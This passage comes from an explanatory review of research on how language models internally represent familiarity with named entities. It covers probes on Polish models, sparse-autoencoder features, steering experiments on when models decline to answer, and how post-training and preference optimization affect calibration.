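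For 85 other entities, average accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, but the average KEEN score hardly changed, going from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers took the vectors for the name from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still held the information but failed to use it in its answers, much like the stored but unrecalled facts that Calderon and colleagues found. A probe on the name can therefore overestimate how much a model will get right.

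### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* tests for familiarity more directly, using the Bielik family of Polish assistants and the sets of 42 famous, obscure and invented names described earlier. The prompt asks in Polish who or what the entity is and requests a one-sentence answer. The main results are based on activity at the last token of the prompt, because a rare string of letters can produce unusual activity at the name whether or not the model has learned anything about the entity.

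Besides ordinary probes, the study measures how concentrated the activity is across a layer's neurons. If neuron i has activity aᵢ, its share of the total is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ (sum of all the squared activities)

One measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares. If four neurons are equally active, each has a share of 0.25 and the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one neuron accounts for all the activity, the sum is 1. The study also used entropy, which is higher when activity is more spread out. Neither measure needs training, although the study used the labels to pick the better measure and the best layer.

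With that choice, concentration separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every subject and at every model size. Trained probes scored 0.99 to 1.00. Picking the best of dozens of layers raises scores, so chance is above 0.5. When the study shuffled the labels and repeated the selection, 5% of the shuffles scored above roughly 0.70 to 0.74, which is far below the real results. The results also held up when the study chose the layer on half of the athletes and tested it on the other half (0.93 to 0.97 for concentration).

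The table compares these results with the models' answers about the famous athletes.

| Bielik model (parameters) | Famous vs. invented (AUROC) | Famous vs. obscure (AUROC) | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
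| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five sampled answers passed. The strict grader penalized answers cut off by the length limit, which makes the smaller models look worse than they were. The lenient grader accepted omissions and cut-offs but not invented achievements. Under both graders, fully correct athletes showed the same rise with model size. The smallest model's internal activity differed clearly between famous and invented athletes, but small Bielik models often made up details, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

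The signal was also much worse at separating right from wrong answers within the famous group. In the eight comparisons with enough athletes on each side, probes scored from 0.58 to 0.93. Selecting the best layer can produce scores above 0.7 by chance in groups this small, so most of these results are weak evidence. A familiar name indicates that the model has learned about the athlete, but the model may still get the details wrong.

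Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. This would be expected if the signal mainly measures how much a model has learned about a name, because the model has learned almost nothing about either group. A system could use the signal to decide when to search the web, but not to conclude that a person doesn't exist.

### Graded or all-or-nothing

A comparison between famous and invented names can't show whether familiarity comes in degrees, because an on-off signal could separate the two groups as well as one that rises steadily with exposure. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) therefore assembled 1,440 entities from the same four subjects. Of these, 1,200 are real, divided into ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 are invented.

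He trained a probe to distinguish the three most viewed groups from the invented names, then used it to score all the real entities in 12 models. PLLuM is a second Polish family, which its developers built partly by further training Llama and Mistral models on Polish text. Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual models without a special focus on Polish. The table shows the largest model from each family.

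| Model | Real vs. invented (AUROC) | Correlation of score with page views | Correct answers about the most viewed tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 68% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 25% (when it answered) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 16% |

In Bielik-11B, the familiarity score rose with popularity across the whole range. Accuracy also rose, from 6% in the least viewed group to 68% in the most viewed. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, real entities scored higher than invented ones, but their scores barely varied with popularity. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.35, while no Gemma-4 or Qwen3 model exceeded 0.11.

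Training on Polish text probably explains much of it. Brzezinka also tested the models from which two of the PLLuM models descend. The correlation rose from 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 for PLLuM-12B, and from 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 for its PLLuM descendant. The PLLuM versions had also gone through their own instruction tuning, so the extra Polish text may not account for the whole rise.

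Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may look all-or-nothing here only because they have learned so little about these people and places. Qwen3-14B got 84% of its answers wrong even for the most viewed tenth. If most of the list is obscure to a model, its familiarity varies little from name to name, which leaves little for page views in Poland to track. Brzezinka's training method also favors a two-way result, because the probe learned to separate two groups, not to rank names within them. KEEN, which was trained on accuracy measured on a continuous scale, detected differences of degree in several models with no Polish specialization.

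Page views also limit the correlation, because they hardly track training mentions among obscure entities, as Mozafari and colleagues found. In a pilot with the 336 real entities from the earlier study, the correlation averaged 0.75, but those entities were mostly very famous or very obscure, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The probability that models assign to names alone also rises with page views, and *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found a stronger link in larger models. Together, the results suggest that the signal grows with exposure, but researchers can easily miss it if they test a model on entities it has learned little about.

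### Ruling out name length and spelling

Invented names might differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the model's knowledge. In the first Bielik study, token count separated the names of famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model splits words. For the larger set, Brzezinka chose invented names so that token count performed close to chance (0.50 to 0.57).

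Spelling is harder to control for. A simple classifier that used only short letter sequences separated the real names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.93, so they must also be using something else, but the margin is not large. It is smallest for Qwen3-14B, whose score also hardly varied with popularity, so much of that model's apparent recognition could come from spelling.

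The activity can contain a trace of a name's rarity even before the model has processed anything. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a measure based on the length of the vector that the model first looks up for a name's token, which is shorter for unknown entities. This length could indicate that a name is unusual, but the model has not yet combined the name's parts, so the length can't distinguish an unknown person from a famous one whose name contains the same rare token.

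Comparing famous names with obscure real ones avoids the problem of invented spellings, and this comparison gave separation scores of 0.97 to 1.00 for athletes in Bielik. Famous people may still have more recognizable names, which can be tested by keeping the names fixed and changing the model. Gemma-4 separated famous from invented names about as well as Bielik for cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00) but less well for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87), whose fame is more local to Poland. The PLLuM comparison is a better test because the original models and their descendants split the names into the same tokens. The scores followed popularity more closely after the training on Polish text, and spelling can't explain that change.

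The wording of the question can also make a probe less reliable. For most pairs of subjects, a Bielik probe trained on one worked well on the other, but AUROC fell as low as 0.64 when the probe was trained on cities, the only subject whose question began "What is" instead of "Who is". When cities and writers shared the same neutral question, a probe trained on writers separated real cities from invented ones almost perfectly, though probes trained on cities still did worse on writers (0.82 to 0.98).

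Switching the question from Polish to English, with the names unchanged, made little difference to a probe's performance on entities it had been trained on in the other language. For new entities, Bielik's probes kept at least 98% of their AUROC, while Gemma-4's kept 74% to 93%. A probe that works on one list of questions may therefore need retraining for another.

### Why some errors look like knowledge

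The Bielik results don't explain why a model's internal activity is a good indicator of whether it knows an athlete but a poor indicator of whether its answer is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, first released in October 2025, proposes that internal activity reflects whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, and that a model can recall a misleading association just as it recalls a fact.

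The paper gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in text. An association like this can help a model answer some questions about Obama correctly, but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The paper calls this an associated hallucination. If a model guesses that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the name has contributed almost nothing to the answer, and the paper calls the error an unassociated hallucination.

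To classify errors the model actually made, the researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. They then blocked later tokens from receiving information from the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. A wrong answer counted as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

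They next trained detectors to tell correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Vectors at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

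The model's internal activity suggests why detectors catch unassociated errors more easily than associated ones. For both correct answers and associated errors, the model represented the name strongly, and its middle layers passed a lot of information from the name to the last token. The vectors at the last token then differed greatly from person to person, and the model concentrated its probability on a few answers. For unassociated errors, little information arrived from the name. The vectors stayed fairly similar across people because they mostly reflected the wording of the question, and the model spread its probability over many answers. A detector can easily learn to spot this pattern in unassociated errors, but it can't use the pattern to catch associated errors because they don't produce it.

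Some of the resemblance comes from the sorting method. The researchers counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, so they selected the errors most likely to resemble recall. They acknowledge this for attention, but point out that the vectors at the name and at the last token, which they did not use for sorting, showed the same resemblance. An AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance, so the activity contains some information about truth, but not enough to rely on.

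In the least popular group, associated errors made up only 1% of answers, while unassociated errors, which these detectors can catch, made up 94%. In the most popular group, the shares were 14% and 34%, so about seven in ten errors were still detectable. A larger model would probably make fewer unassociated errors about famous people, so these detectors would miss a larger share of its errors.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* adds evidence from a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to rate whether it knows an answer. Among 1,149 trivia questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, its ratings were somewhat higher when it kept giving the same wrong answer. Adding a false but related sentence before a question also raised the ratings, while accuracy fell slightly. The study did not compare these results with the model before this training, so the training may have caused this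 sensitivity. But the results fit the idea that a strong association can look like knowledge in any measure based on the signal, including the model's own rating.

### Probes that read the whole question

KEEN gives an entity one score, so it can't predict that a model will know where Napoleon was born but not which military academy he attended. A probe at the end of the question might, because by then the model has processed both the name and what is being asked about it. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to distinguish trivia questions each model had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly. The probes used the difference between the average vectors for the two groups, as in the example above, and were then tested on other kinds of question.

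The study compared the probes with the models' stated confidence and with a classifier given only the text of the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Questions | Text of the question | Stated confidence | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
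| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text-based classifier did best on trivia for most models, but it got much worse on new kinds of factual question, presumably because it had learned which trivia topics are hard. The probes generalized better, so the models' internal activity contains information about what they can answer that isn't apparent from the wording of the question. On these new factual questions, the activity also predicted whether the models could answer better than their stated confidence did. None of the methods worked for word problems, where success depends more on calculation than on recalling facts.

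The probes may be detecting familiarity in much of this test, since the birth-year questions differ only in the person they ask about. Among Mistral-7B's correct answers, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, while those about actors such as Jim Carter scored low. The answer about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored high, although it was off by ten years. The researchers did not compare right and wrong answers about equally popular people, which would be needed to separate familiarity from knowledge of the particular fact.

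Familiarity predicts accuracy when the entities tested vary widely in popularity. Brzezinka used the probe that distinguishes real names from invented ones to predict which real entities a model would mostly get wrong, and it scored 0.76 for Bielik-11B and 0.72 for PLLuM-12B. In Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the probe still had some predictive value after he accounted for page views and subject. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed did slightly better for Bielik and PLLuM (0.81 and 0.78), but the model has to answer first.

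### A signal most of these models did not act on

The Bielik models' internal signal almost never led to a warning in their answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* reports two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones. Both refusals came from the largest model. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, but Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompt, still declined in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones.

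The larger study had a similar result. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented entities, and never refused. Models with a more graded internal signal did not abstain more, since Bielik-11B had the most graded signal of the four models and Gemma-4-12B had one of the least graded.

In Gemma-4-12B, declining to answer was at least related to familiarity. The seven famous athletes the model declined to describe were mostly ones with low internal familiarity (AUROC 0.96). Among obscure and invented athletes, however, the same signal predicted which ones it would decline little better than chance. Brzezinka also altered the signal in this model, which changed how often it declined. But familiarity can't be the only influence on its replies, because the subject also made a large difference. The model declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about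 real athletes, writers and musicians, and only 3% of the time when asked about real cities.

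## Changing the familiarity signal to see what it does

The link between Gemma-4-12B's familiarity signal and its abstention doesn't prove that the signal causes the abstention, because a probe can find information in a model's activity that the model never uses. Similarly, a passenger can judge a car's speed from the engine noise, but playing a recording of a faster engine wouldn't speed up the car.

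To test whether a signal has an effect, researchers change it while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. They usually do this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's vector at one or more tokens. In the earlier two-number example, adding the direction (2, −1) to the vector for a typical unknown name, (1, 2), gives (3, 1), the vector for a typical known name. If the model declined to answer before the change and answers after it, the direction can affect whether the model answers. But the model may not normally rely on that direction, because a large change can have effects that no ordinary question would produce.

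### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

Ferrando and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work on this question builds on or challenges. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found their directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the vectors from one layer of a model out of a large dictionary of fixed directions, called features:

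vector ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength for the current token. Training pushes nearly all of the strengths to zero, so each vector has to be a sum of a few features. As a result, many features come to match something a person can recognize, such as an apologetic tone. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers have to search for the ones that interest them.

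Ferrando and colleagues asked the base model about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and used its answers to label each entity as known or unknown. They recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of unknown entities that activate it minus the share of known ones, or the reverse for a feature that detects known entities. For example, a feature that is active for 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.60.

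The researchers wanted features that work for any type of entity, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. They also dropped features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the top known-entity feature responds to the real versions of these names.

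Neither feature is a perfect detector. On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53% and the known-entity feature for 6%. The unknown-entity feature might also respond partly to surprising words. In ordinary web text, the tokens that activated it tended to be somewhat less predictable than average, although its strength had no correlation with how predictable a token was.

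### Steering a chat model

Ferrando and colleagues next tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declines some questions about entities it doesn't know. When they added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. With the same steering, it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player.

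Adding the known-entity direction had a smaller, opposite effect. The model declined slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction. The edited model declined much less often, which suggests that the direction matters even without a large artificial boost.

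These features came from the base model, which Google had not trained to decline questions. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the base model's activity on ordinary text and chose the features using its answers. Yet the same features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably used a signal that already existed. If so, developers can teach a model how to respond to obscure names without teaching it which names are obscure.

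The effect depends heavily on the strength of the push. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the chat model answered Berlin without steering and "Germany" with a weak push. With a stronger one, it replied that it had no access to such information. The main experiment used pushes about twice as long as the vector they changed. At a strength within that experiment's range, the model called Barnhorst "a professional soccer player", although all the players in the dataset played basketball. The strongest pushes produced nonsense.

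The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention.

### Effects on recall and on saying "yes"

The signal may affect whether a model retrieves a fact as well as whether it declines to answer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them copy an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in Gemma 2 2B promotes words such as "NBA", and another promotes the names of his teams, the Clippers and the Raptors.

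These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction, the heads attended less even to a known name, and the known-entity direction had the opposite effect. To check that this wasn't a general effect of steering, they repeated the test with ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity direction lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference was significant for only one, so this part of the account is much less certain for the larger model.

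The researchers also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew each entity. The model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted this preference only slightly in the expected direction. Its "yes" is therefore a poor indicator of its internal signal, at least with this question.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers published a more detailed account of how such a signal might work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They broke the model's activity into features and estimated how strongly each one raised or lowered the others on a single prompt. Researchers call a set of features connected this way a circuit.

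One test used Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognize. The model wrote "pickleball" when it had to continue a plain sentence about the sport he plays. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologized and replied that it could find no record of him.

According to the researchers, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Names activate "unknown name" features by default, which make declining more likely. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress both groups and allow the model to answer "basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate these known-entity and known-answer features, so the model apologizes.

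Interventions supported much of this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, some of its replies suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit probably explains only part of the behavior.

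The account may also explain errors about familiar entities. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for known entities and answers, which held back the "can't answer" features even though the model had no suitable paper to name. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" features, the model eventually declined. Without any intervention, it declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

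The researchers were unsure whether to call this self-knowledge. The circuit distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the model may only be guessing from a familiar name that it can answer. The Karpathy error fits that reading. The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts that the researchers chose because their method gave clear results on them. They acknowledge that it often doesn't.

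### A model that seems to answer by default

Other models may work differently. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answers by default and declines only in special cases. The model declined 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. The model seems to decline in response to recent dates rather than obscurity.

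Kazei also searched 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B. Several were associated with declining to answer, but none marked made-up answers in general. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the autoencoder was trained on the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's activity.

The result doesn't directly contradict the account of Claude. A typical obscure question in Kazei's set is who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The Academy Awards are famous, so a model that declines by default might recognize the subject and guess the winner, as Claude did with Karpathy's paper. To compare the two accounts fairly, researchers would need to ask Qwen about people it doesn't recognize.

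Kazei's steering tests also show how much the scoring method matters. The direction they used separates declined questions from wrong answers, so it represents declining rather than familiarity. Kazei added it once, at the last token of the prompt. With a push about 0.9 times as long as the vector, 97% of previously wrong answers began with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% of the replies were refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such words, without changing its internal activity, had about the same result, which suggests that in Qwen this direction mostly controls the first word.

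Steering the model in the opposite direction made it answer most of the questions it had declined, but 77% of its replies to those questions were wrong. The steering removed the signal that an entity was unfamiliar but did not uncover any hidden knowledge.

### Steering Gemma-4-12B in both directions

Brzezinka got the largest shifts in abstention by steering Gemma-4-12B, using the sets of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes described earlier. He subtracted the average vector for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the famous ones, which gives a direction toward familiarity. During generation, he added a multiple of this direction to one layer at every token.

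Without steering, the model declined to describe 24% of the famous athletes. Pushing its activity toward unfamiliarity raised this steadily to 100%. For the obscure and invented athletes, pushing toward familiarity lowered the rate from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Pushing equally hard in random directions garbled the model's output but never made it decline, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

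These pushes were much smaller, relative to the length of the vector, than those of Ferrando and colleagues. The largest was about 0.4 times as long as a typical vector in that layer, and the one that eliminated abstention was about 0.13 times as long. However, Brzezinka changed the vector at every token, including those of the answer as the model wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control abstention, but not that the signal formed while the model reads the question normally does so.

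The direction may also contain more than familiarity. It contrasts famous athletes with a mixture of obscure and invented ones, so it could include differences in how the names are spelled. Brzezinka tested it on the same athletes he had used to build it, although a separate check showed that directions built from only some of the athletes were nearly identical. He did not test whether steering could make the models that never declined start declining.

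With steering, the model no longer declined to describe any of the obscure or invented athletes, even though the signal had barely predicted which ones it would decline to describe without steering. Changing a signal can therefore change a behavior even when the signal's natural variation doesn't predict that behavior.

### A good detector that steers badly

The reverse can also happen. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on questions about 50 invented and 50 real entities. A probe separated the two groups perfectly, but steering with the difference between their average vectors made the model invent answers more often. The study also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying this feature by up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often.

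Ferrando and colleagues had successfully steered the same model with a different feature, taken from layer 15 instead of layer 22. A feature that detects unfamiliar names therefore may not control how the model responds to them.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found that the angle between a direction for detecting invented entities and a direction that produces refusals doesn't predict whether steering will work. This weakens one possible explanation, that steering fails when the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the study, the cosines in four models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Consistent with the finding, the familiarity and refusal directions in Gemma-4-12B had a cosine of −0.14, and steering with the familiarity direction still worked very well.

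Mixing the two directions was more useful. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction made Gemma 2 2B decline 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of questions about more plausible ones. It wrongly declined only about 2% of questions about real entities. The test had 115 questions, so these rates are rough.

### Testing the signal at its normal strength

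*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) challenges Ferrando and colleagues most directly. Che and Li first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The original figure was nearly 100%, and part of the difference comes from scoring. The original method, which searches for typical phrases, would have put abstention at 92% for the same steered replies.

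Che and Li then measured how far this steering pushes the unknown-entity feature outside its normal range. Across another 400 questions, its strength never exceeded 32 without steering, while the published method raises it to about 118. They set the feature to different strengths at the last token of the name only:

| Strength of the unknown-entity feature | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|
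| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (near the top of its normal range) | 38.5% |
| 118 (as in the published steering) | 49.0% |

The first increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. For comparison, the researchers tested a direction for refusing instructions. It raised refusals by 29 percentage points at a normal strength, so their method can detect such effects.

The known-entity feature did no better in a test with two names for the same entity. Gemma's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher when questions used a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole vector from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the strength of the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The gain therefore depends on other information in the vector at the name.

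The features might be poor measures of familiarity, so Che and Li also tested directions based on the difference between average vectors. They paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the strength of the signal between them. Giving a known entity the signal of an unknown one tests whether the signal is enough to cause abstention, and the reverse swap tests whether abstention depends on it. The table shows how much of the normal difference in abstention each swap produced or removed.

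| Signal | Known entity gets "unknown" signal | Unknown entity gets "known" signal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference of averages, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects of the two features differed significantly from zero. The broader directions had much larger effects, but the two models showed opposite patterns. In Llama, the "unknown" signal at normal strength made the model abstain almost as often as it does for unknown entities. Removing that signal from an unknown entity changed little, perhaps because other activity carries the same information. In Gemma, abstention depended heavily on the signal, but the signal alone did not produce most of it.

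Che and Li also cite a replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and disabling several features increased hallucination.

These tests change one token in one layer, so they may understate what the signal does across the whole model. In the comparison test, removing the refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by about 5 percentage points, while removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. A similar difference could explain why abstention fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from all of the model's weights, but hardly changed when Che and Li reduced the feature at a single token.

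## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Developers of several open models publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. Researchers can ask every checkpoint the same questions to see which stage changed the model's probabilities, its stated confidence or how readily it declines to answer. The steering experiments suggest that a base model already contains information about which names are unfamiliar, and these comparisons help show whether post-training preserves that information.

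### GPT-4 and the temperature adjustment

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better calibrated before post-training than after it. This finding is the usual evidence for the claim that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report and attributes the harm to developers optimizing for accuracy and mostly not tracking calibration.

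A year before the GPT-4 report, Kadavath and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion. As Moon summarizes it, their models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback only until the researchers tuned a single number, the temperature T. It rescales the probability of every option:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to four options. With T = 2, each probability becomes its square root, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.64, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10. The options stay in the same order, but the model no longer looks nearly certain.

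Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every question, so it can't add information about any of them. If it restores calibration, post-training has mostly made the model overconfident without destroying the ability of its probabilities to rank answers. A signal that distinguishes Pelé from a reserve goalkeeper could remain after post-training, although anyone who took the probabilities at face value would trust the model too much.

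### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the training or the format causes the miscalibration. They gave MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which they tested both with plain text and with the chat format.

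Average calibration error was 6 points for the base models, 19 for the post-trained models with plain text and 22 with the chat format. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase in error on this test. It also raised accuracy by about 4 points. The increase in error varied widely by model, from 6 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

The tuned models were also worse calibrated when asked for their confidence. Each model rated all four options in turn, so three of every four ratings concerned a wrong answer. When the models gave percentages, the average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned models in the chat format. A model that rated everything 100% would have an error of 75 points, so the tuned models' percentages did little to separate right options from wrong ones. P(True) had a lower error, but it also rose, from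 10 points for the base models to 29 for the tuned models.

The chat format also biased models toward their own answers. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's reply or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal levels such as "high". With percentages, the gap was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

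The "own" answers included all four options, so the model often rated an answer it would not have chosen. The bias therefore seems to come from the answer's position in the conversation. Moving an answer to the user's message improved calibration, but part of that gain is expected because lowering an overconfident model's confidence usually improves its calibration. The researchers did not test whether the bias is larger for obscure subjects. But when someone asks a chatbot about a footballer's birthplace and then asks how sure it is, the answer is in the chatbot's own message, which is the position that inflates confidence.

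### Why preference training might exaggerate confidence

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both penalize a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a model's only information about a player's birthplace is that 30% of similar players were born in Madrid. Its average penalty is 0.61 if it assigns Madrid a probability of 0.3, and 1.64 if it assigns 0.9.

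Preference training often uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which works differently. The model sees a preferred reply and a rejected one, and its penalty is:

−ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βm)))

Here β is a constant and m is the margin, which is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 when βm is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. It keeps falling as the margin widens, so training always favors a wider margin. Huang and colleagues argue that this pushes a model toward near-certainty even about entities it has no information about. Their proof considers a pair with a fixed preference, but if raters disagree about similar pairs, the best margin is finite.

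Two comparisons of training methods fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with three methods on identical data and found that confidence was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but not after DPO or reinforcement learning. For trivia questions, however, the rejected reply in its DPO data was blank, which teaches a model to prefer a right answer over no answer, rather than over a wrong one. Other preference data might therefore have a different effect.

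Huang and colleagues tested their explanation by repeatedly training an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on the same preference data. Across 22,267 questions, they counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95. Between the first and eighth passes, these errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a cap on the margin, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

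This is good evidence that unlimited margins can cause confident errors under prolonged training. But after one pass, capping the margins reduced confident errors by only 39, and the starting model already made 1,615. So before training became unusually long, unlimited margins explained little of the overconfidence in that experiment.

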